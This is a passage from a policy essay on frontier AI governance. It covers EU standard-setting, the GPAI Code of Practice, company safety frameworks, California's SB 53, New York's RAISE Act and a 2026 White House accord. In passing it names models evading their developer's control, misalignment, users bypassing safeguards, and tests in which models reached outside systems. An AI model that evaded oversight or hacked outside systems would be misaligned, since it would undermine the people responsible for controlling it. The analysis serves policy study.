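Harmonised standards previously covered matters such as the flammability of toys. The researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell observed that the AI Act is the first law to use them to show compliance with fundamental rights. Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, accept that the system works well for making products compatible and setting minimum levels of health and safety. But they argue in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* that it lacks the public scrutiny and participation that decisions about rights need.

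The problem is easiest to see with bias. Article 10 requires providers to look for biases in their data and to prevent or reduce them, and *Standardised bias?*, an analysis of that article, notes that it leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Suppose a recruitment tool considers 1,000 men, of whom 500 are qualified, and 1,000 women, of whom 400 are. It shortlists 300 men and 240 women, all qualified:

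| Test of fairness | Men | Women | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 30% | 24% | No |
| Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 60% | 60% | Yes |

Engineers can calculate both figures, but choosing between them requires a view about what employers owe to applicants. Under the first test, the tool should not reproduce the existing difference in qualifications, while under the second it may. Someone also has to decide who counts as qualified and how large a gap is tolerable. A committee that wrote either test into a standard would be deciding a question about discrimination that courts or parliaments normally decide.

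JTC 21 has sometimes declined to turn a legal provision into a technical rule. The Act as first adopted let providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to correct bias where this was "strictly necessary". James Davenport, who convenes the working group on data, explained in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* that the group had not standardised this provision because it was a conditional permission rather than a requirement, and because the committee lacked precedents and specific knowledge of how to standardise such words.

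More often the experts describe a process. They may specify the steps for finding bias without saying how much bias is too much. Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that this tendency makes it harder to enforce an outcome. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) had predicted the resulting gap, where neither the law nor the standards answer the difficult political questions.

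The Commission's checklist for assessing standards may widen the gap. Under the checklist, standards should contain clear requirements and reproducible tests that leave no room for arbitrary choices, but drafters should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. It is hard to see how they could define an "acceptable" risk to fundamental rights without interpreting the word. Drafters who follow this instruction will leave the provider to decide which risks are acceptable.

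The Commission has several replies to the objection. It assesses every standard before citing it, and for AI it is using its own staff instead of outside consultants. Parliament or any member state can object to a cited standard, which may lead the Commission to withdraw it. In its standardisation request, the Commission requires CEN and CENELEC to involve experts on fundamental rights and to report every six months on who is taking part. Providers may also show compliance without using a standard, although this is expensive enough that most will probably prefer the standard. The Commission also says the technical work needs industry's expertise.

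These safeguards counter the objection that a private committee makes the final decision. They are less effective against a standard that doesn't address the difficult question, because an official comparing it with an equally vague law may find no reason to reject it.

### Two rulings and an Ombudsman's inquiry

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has twice ruled on the legal status of harmonised standards. In the first case, James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, had used crushed rock under a youth centre in Dublin, and the floors cracked when minerals in the rock swelled. The builder sued the supplier, and the dispute depended partly on a European standard for such material. In 2016 the Court held that it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. A private body writes the standard, but the Commission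 requests it, monitors it and gives it legal effect by citing it. The standard did not bind the Irish court on whether the supplier had broken its contract.

If standards are part of the law, people should presumably be able to read them for free. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright. In March 2024 the Court overturned the refusal and, according to Euronews, found an overriding public interest in disclosure. EN 18286 is sold as a download, but the Commission has had to provide access on request since the standard was cited.

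Neither ruling dealt with access to drafts, minutes or the names of the people who attended the meetings. The Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the earlier papers remain the private property of CEN and CENELEC. The public therefore gains a right to see the text only after the period for changing it is over. People can comment earlier, during the public enquiry, but by then the experts have settled the structure and most of the wording.

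Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and apply the rules on balance that govern the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that those rules would require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the AI providers whose knowledge the committee needs. This is a fair objection to adopting the rules in full, but requiring members to name their employer or client would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission mainly said that it would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

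The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She considered that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that its review of their texts was meaningful. She still made several suggestions on transparency, though she cannot compel the Commission to follow them. Two days later, the European Ombudsman publicised them in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

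The request was well timed because, by early October, the Commission had proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology, welcomed the proposal (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). The 2012 regulation gives the Commission its power to request and assess standards, establishes the right to object to them, and provides for the four societal organisations' access and funding, so replacing it reopens all of these arrangements. During negotiations, Parliament and the member governments could add a duty to disclose affiliations, which would do more than an appeal to CEN and CENELEC's goodwill.

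### A code written by independent experts

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties were to apply from August 2025, but no European standard existed for them, so the Act provided for a code of practice that companies could follow in the meantime.

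The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to write the code of practice, all independent of the providers and most of them academics. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a copyright lawyer, led the group on transparency and copyright. Three other groups dealt with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald, who studies AI in medicine, chaired the group on risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. One of her vice-chairs was Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the work on frontier regulation and risk thresholds discussed earlier.

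Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions in its opening consultation. All participants could comment on the drafts, but only the model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. The chairs kept control of the text, so Corporate Europe Observatory overstated the providers' role when it concluded in January 2025 that they would do the bulk of the work. The providers did have further leverage, because signing was voluntary and a code that none of the leading developers accepted would have been of little use.

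The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final Code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The treatment of discrimination changed most visibly. The first draft listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, the compulsory list had shrunk to four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
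- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Discrimination had moved to a list of risks that providers might consider. Civil society groups objected, and the final version partly addressed their concerns. Signatories must always assess the four listed risks and must also consider whether their model creates other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

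The change suited companies that wanted a shorter list, but it also has a legal explanation. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, while much weaker models can also discriminate on a large scale. The drafts don't show which consideration mattered more to the chairs.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and other companies signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission and the member states' representatives on the AI Board approved the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, but it does not create a presumption of conformity. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission how they do so.

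### What the safety chapter leaves to developers

Each signatory with a systemic-risk model must write a safety framework that explains how it will test for dangers and respond to them. For every systemic risk it identifies, the developer must normally define risk tiers based on what the model can do, and say which tiers are acceptable. It must also add a safety margin for uncertainty. It may develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable under its own criteria. Koessler and colleagues recommended a similar reliance on capabilities, but they considered regulators the most legitimate actors to set the limit.

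As with ISO/IEC 42001, two signatories can therefore set different limits for the same danger if each can justify its choice. Each developer also sets its own safety margin for errors in its tests. Suppose a company will accept no more than a threefold rise in a novice's chance of making a biological weapon. If its tests might miss a third of the real effect, a measured twofold rise could mean a real threefold rise, so the company should set its limit at a measured twofold rise. A company with more confidence in its tests would set that limit closer to threefold.

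The chairs were able to agree on deadlines and procedures for all signatories, but not on a common level of acceptable risk. Under the Code, a signatory must give the AI Office its framework within five working days of confirming it, and a report on each model by the time of release. It has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and ten days to report one that involves a death. Outside evaluators must test each model unless it is at least as safe as one that has already passed or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

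There are defensible reasons for that. The science of measuring these risks was immature, and a number fixed in 2025 might soon have looked arbitrary. The Code also requires companies to state and justify a limit that they could previously have kept vague, which lets a regulator compare limits across companies. If one developer's limit is twice as high as its competitors', the AI Office can ask why. However, the Office has no figure of its own to cite, and if limits gradually rise across the industry, no single company will stand out.

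Signatories also need help with the procedural duties. Commitment 8, on responsibility inside the company, requires a developer to assign people to oversee risk, own it, support and monitor its management, and provide assurance that the system works. The developer must also give them enough money, staff, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, is a legal analysis of this commitment. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a detailed checklist for dividing these responsibilities. Implementing the Code has therefore produced another layer of rules, this time under the name of a public authority.

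### What the Commission can enforce

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their providers until a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order a company to reduce a systemic risk or withdraw its model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on sale when the duties began, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

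The Commission enforces the Act, not the Code. If a signatory released a model that exceeded the risk tier the company had set, the Commission would have to show that the company had failed in its legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, and the broken commitment would be strong evidence of that failure. A developer that had set a looser tier and stayed within it would be harder to pursue, because the Commission would first have to argue that the tier was too high.

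National authorities are primarily responsible for overseeing high-risk systems, but they cannot enforce the postponed requirements until December 2027 at the earliest. A provider that adopts EN 18286 today is therefore preparing for a duty that does not yet bind it. The authorities can already act against practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring, with fines of up to 7 percent of turnover or €35 million. Developers of the most powerful models also already face fines, under a duty whose limits they largely set themselves.

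## Company safety frameworks and the laws that rely on them

Developers set limits for themselves in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024. A framework names a dangerous capability and the level at which it becomes a concern. It also describes how the company will test for the capability, which safeguards the company will need if a model reaches that level, and who decides whether those safeguards are good enough. The frameworks began as voluntary policies, but since January 2026 California has been able to fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and New York will be able to do so from January 2027.

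### One danger in three frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all cover the danger in the earlier example, a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon:

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and threshold | "Significantly" helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Gives novices "meaningful" help to create known threats | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
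| Baseline | None stated for this threshold | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Test | Not fixed in advance | Automated tests with preset scores, then deeper studies if needed | "Early warning" tests with alert thresholds |
| Safeguards | Filters on requests and answers, access controls, attack testing and security | Protection against misuse before outside release, plus security | Protection against misuse, a written safety case and security |
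| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |

Each company wrote the entries in its own column, and no entry gives a probability. OpenAI comes closest by defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not specify how likely that harm may become. In Koessler and colleagues' terms, the companies have capability thresholds but no published risk threshold behind them.

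OpenAI's automated tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release. The company sets in advance the scores that suggest a model has crossed the threshold, but its Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence. Google DeepMind designs its alerts to go off before a model reaches the critical level. If an alert goes off while the company thinks the model is still far from that level, the company may reset it. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024 because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve beforehand. This flexibility makes sense when a single score can be as misleading as those in Hong and colleagues' trial, but outsiders cannot tell beforehand which result would stop a model's release.

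No outsider can block a release under any of the three frameworks. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without waiting for its advice, although the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's two decision-makers inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Frontier Risk's review of the April 2026 update, found the framework's new governance section thin and its external accountability limited.

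Outside checks are mostly optional. OpenAI promises independent testing only for some models and "when available and feasible". Anthropic requires an outside review if the public version of its report on a model able to automate AI research omits important information, or if the Trust asks for one. Crossing the biological threshold does not by itself trigger a review.

### When a rival takes fewer precautions

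OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure a model's help against a fixed starting point, which avoids the problem of ten small increases adding up to a sixfold one. All three companies let their competitors' conduct affect how much risk they will accept. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do when it judges how much risk its own release would add. Anthropic allows a similar argument, but the board and the Trust must both approve any decision in which that argument plays a major role.

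Suppose a rival's unprotected model already triples a novice's chance of success. With the values used earlier, 100 attempts a year and a one-in-a-thousand chance without AI, that model adds an average of one successful attack every five years. A second, equally helpful model adds almost no risk, because attackers can already use the first. Its developer can truthfully report an added risk near zero, as can the developers of a third and fourth. The public still faces three times the original risk, and would even if the first company withdrew its model.

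Anthropic partly addresses this problem by promising to say when its models pose a high absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. Readers would then learn of the danger, but no company would have a duty to reduce it.

### Promises under revision

Companies have revised these documents often, sometimes after finding them hard to follow. Anthropic's log of its revisions (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 entry in which the company admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. One set of tests was also not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer mentioned in its policy. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic said that the deadline had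 led to rushed testing and that nobody could yet calculate a reliable buffer. Both reasons are plausible, and the company deserves credit for disclosing the lapses, but it was also making the case for relaxing requirements it had missed.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that misuse was more likely to come from many users bypassing a model's safeguards than from an employee stealing the model. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

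The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the May 2025 version, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to meet the stricter industry-wide standard alone.

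Anthropic gives a collective action problem as its reason. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this has not happened yet. It still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if strong evidence shows that all relevant competitors have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

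Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read a draft and told TIME that moving away from fixed thresholds could let danger build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The change also removes the old promise in a close race with less careful rivals, when keeping it would have hurt the company most. Anthropic's argument about the limits of acting alone is still serious, and it leads the company to conclude in the policy, as many of its critics do, that third parties should ultimately determine which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate.

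In April 2025, OpenAI changed both the dangers it tracks and its rule for releasing models. It stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, saying the problem needed solutions across society and did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for wider solutions did not excuse OpenAI from acting itself. OpenAI's earlier framework had described a critical level at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest.

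OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) reported. Under the new rule, it may release a model with "High" capability if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI had come to see its old method, which repeated the capability tests on the protected model, as flawed. The criticism is fair, since a model that refuses a tester's questions may still answer a user who finds a way around the refusals. But the new rule requires a judgement about what is sufficient, while the old one relied more on a score. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new version as clearly better organised but "totally inadequate", partly because it said so little about how certain the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

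### The Seoul commitments and the record since

Governments first gave these documents an official role at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* notes that 16 companies committed there to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. The companies chose their own thresholds and faced no penalty for missing the deadline.

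METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found twelve published policies, ten of them from the original 16 signatories. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were missing. The existence of a policy also says little about its content:

| Element | Policies that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Who is accountable | 12 |
| How the company will update the policy | 12 |
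| How often it will test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| How it will draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

Every policy explained how the company could change it. Four set no conditions for halting development, although the Seoul text had covered development as well as release. Anthropic's was among the eight that did set such conditions, and its current policy makes its firmest commitments to delay depend on its competitors.

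*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the same twelve companies in more detail, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so much of the shortfall came from things that no company did. Most companies had no numerical limit on acceptable risk and no capability level at which they would pause development.

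Those scores rate documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its framework. The scores also assume that AI developers should manage risk as nuclear or aviation companies do, and they predate the 2026 revisions. The frameworks did lack numerical limits, however, and the current ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set none for the biological threat.

### What California requires

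California's SB 53 turned safety frameworks from a voluntary practice into a legal duty. In the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had already made these frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

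The state chose the harm to prevent. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
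- a model that evades its developer's or user's control

The state also set part of the baseline. The definition excludes information that anyone can find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, so a developer cannot use this exception merely because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the risk thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its internal governance. The law lets the company choose its own thresholds, sets no limit on how high they may be, and does not require the company to use an outside assessor.

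When the company releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, and breaking the company's own framework. Only California's Attorney General can sue. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. For the smallest company that counts as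 large, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its revenue.

The penalty depends on what a developer promised in its framework rather than on how dangerous its model is. Suppose two developers release identical models that double a novice's chance of making a biological weapon. The first had promised not to release any model that raised the chance more than 1.5-fold, and the second had set its limit at threefold. Only the first has broken its framework. A cautious company therefore takes on a legal risk that a lax one avoids, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer a higher threshold or vaguer wording.

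A company can also change its framework, but within 30 days of a material change it must publish the new version and a justification. The section does not require state approval or advance notice. Still, the public can compare the two versions and judge the justification, which makes it harder for a company to weaken its framework unnoticed.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) identified another gap in the law, which gives officials no emergency powers to respond if they learn from one of these reports that a catastrophe is imminent. The Office of Emergency Services can pass a report to other agencies, but the Act does not let it stop a model's release.

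### New York's revised law

New York's legislature originally went further. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that it passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Although "unreasonable" is no more precise than "meaningful", a court rather than the company would have decided what it meant.

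Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It dropped the ban on deployment. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, as California's had.

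| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What developers must publish | A report on each new model and, for large developers, a framework | The same |
| What large developers must follow | Their own framework | Their own framework |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
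| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General |
| State limit on a model's capability or risk | None | None |

The table's entries on New York's framework duty follow MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and Davis Polk describes the division of enforcement. The laws differ mainly in who administers them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules. California gave no agency a comparable power over the content of frameworks. New York could therefore add detail without new legislation, but nobody has yet tested whether its office could set a risk threshold.

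### Which document the law enforces

Companies choose which of their promises California can enforce and how strict those promises are. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. In the same announcement, Anthropic praised the law for preventing companies from quietly abandoning their commitments.

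Anthropic's February 2026 revision was an early test of that claim. The company gave up its best-known commitment less than two months after the law took effect, but SB 53's rule on changing a framework did not apply because the commitment was in the voluntary policy. Anthropic did announce the change and give its reasons, much as the rule would have required. The law also prohibits developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a developer could still face a penalty for claiming to follow a voluntary policy that it was ignoring.

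OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026, when it announced the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). The two documents differ on the most dangerous biological capability, which is the ability to help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or to complete the whole process without human help. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with this capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the capability in the same words but contains no explicit duty to halt development. It bars deployment if OpenAI judges the remaining risk unacceptable.

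The legal document is stricter in other respects. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths, as California's law does, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is on the EU code's compulsory list and is similar to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had stopped tracking a year earlier. However, it sets no risk tiers for manipulation because OpenAI considers its approach still exploratory. Public rules made OpenAI address more harms but still let it decide when each became unacceptable.

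An early dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce a company's own wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability. The group argued that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards its framework required against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). OpenAI denied any breach and said the requirement applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods.

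Each side can cite OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For High cybersecurity capability, it lists protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use as a safeguard, without further conditions. The neighbouring description of the danger mentions misuse by attackers and a model getting around OpenAI's controls, the latter "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A court would have to interpret a sentence that the defendant wrote and could later clarify in its own favour.

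### What planning laws achieved for toxic chemicals

The two state laws are examples of management-based regulation, the method described earlier in which each firm writes its own plan. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer recommend this method when firms differ too much for one prescribed procedure to suit them all and the regulator cannot easily measure the outcome.

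Frontier AI meets both conditions, because developers use different models and safeguards, and no instrument can measure the probability that one of their models will contribute to an attack. A planning law is therefore a reasonable choice under this theory, but the theory does not show that the plans will be strict or effective.

The economist Lori Bennear tested the effect in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). Fourteen American states had passed laws requiring manufacturing plants to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce pollution. Bennear compared how reported releases changed over time at about 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws. Comparing changes instead of levels kept permanent differences between plants from distorting the result.

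Plants under the planning laws cut their reported releases by nearly 30 percent more than other plants did. They were also more likely to take steps to create less pollution. The effect lasted about six years after a state passed its law and then faded, perhaps because plants had found the cheap improvements by then. Some of the reported reduction may also not have been real. In a later study of Massachusetts, Bennear estimated that up to 40 percent of the reported decline could have come from plants that fell below the reporting threshold.

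SB 53 is stronger than many of these laws in that it requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. Massachusetts, for example, required plants to write plans but not to carry them out. SB 53 is also harder to avoid by staying just below a reporting threshold, because the computing total includes later modifications to a model and the revenue total includes affiliates.

Massachusetts required a state-certified planner to approve each plan, an outside check that California lacks. The plants also had a commercial reason to plan well, because using less of a toxic chemical saves money on materials and waste disposal. Some AI safeguards also pay for themselves, such as security that protects a valuable model from theft. Delaying a release or adding a filter that turns away paying customers usually does not, and developers most need outside pressure to take these measures.

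Bennear could measure success because federal law already required each plant to publish its releases in pounds every year. Catastrophic AI incidents are rare, so several years without one could mean either that the frameworks work or that the companies have been lucky. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on safety incidents, but it will combine the figures and leave out the companies' names, so researchers could not use it to compare developers that set strict limits with those that set loose ones.

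## Who would set frontier standards in the United States

California and New York let each developer choose its own limits, and no federal agency has a general power to set them. In 2026 the White House, the leading developers and members of Congress all proposed ways to change this. Most of the proposals would have someone other than the developer examine a dangerous model. They differ on who should write the tests and whether anyone outside the company should be able to stop a release.

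### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump told federal agencies that day to use instead of AI. The executives were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, xAI's Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. The text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits":

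- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets faults fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives everyone's reports

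The clause on hacking responds to recent tests in which AI models reached outside systems. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such tests of their models.

The accord names the dangers but sets no risk thresholds. For example, a company must monitor biosecurity, but it may decide how much a model can help a novice before it withholds the model. The auditor then assesses whether the controls operate "as intended" by the company, so a developer with a loose limit and a reliable filter would pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method.

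The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices as models improve, which could eventually fill in some of this detail. The accord also says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. If Congress did so, the six signatories would already have written much of the detail.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on the board committee is weaker. The White House said the companies "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met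 with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor may therefore start a month before the company must have any standards to audit against, and there is no deadline for the auditor's findings.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal requirements, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that publishing the promises could let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) punish a company that breaks them. The FTC enforces the general law against deceptive business practices. It could readily pursue a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor, but it would find it harder to show that a company's controls were not "robust", because the accord never defines the word.

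The task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, has a limited and temporary role. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and co-leads its working group on implementing the accord. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that he said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The White House set up the task force for 120 days. Counted from its first meeting on 15 October, that period ends on 12 February 2027, twelve days after the last deadline.

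The accord also binds only its signatories, so a newly founded developer would have no obligations under it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### Federal testing, with and without CAISI

The government was already testing some models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give the body now called CAISI access to new models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had made similar agreements by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. CAISI can examine these models before release and report its findings, but it has no power to block their release.

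On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order rules out any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models are covered. Axios' *AI+ Government* found that CAISI had no role in the order.

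Officials briefed the leading companies on the resulting framework in August but decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes its contents based on accounts from people familiar with it. The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but defines neither term. Officials from several agencies review the models in secure facilities, and the developer's staff may have only limited access to a model during its review. This restriction is unusual because most safety rules don't cover a company's internal use of an unreleased model.

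The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers of these models could gain from avoiding review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open models that worry US officials most.

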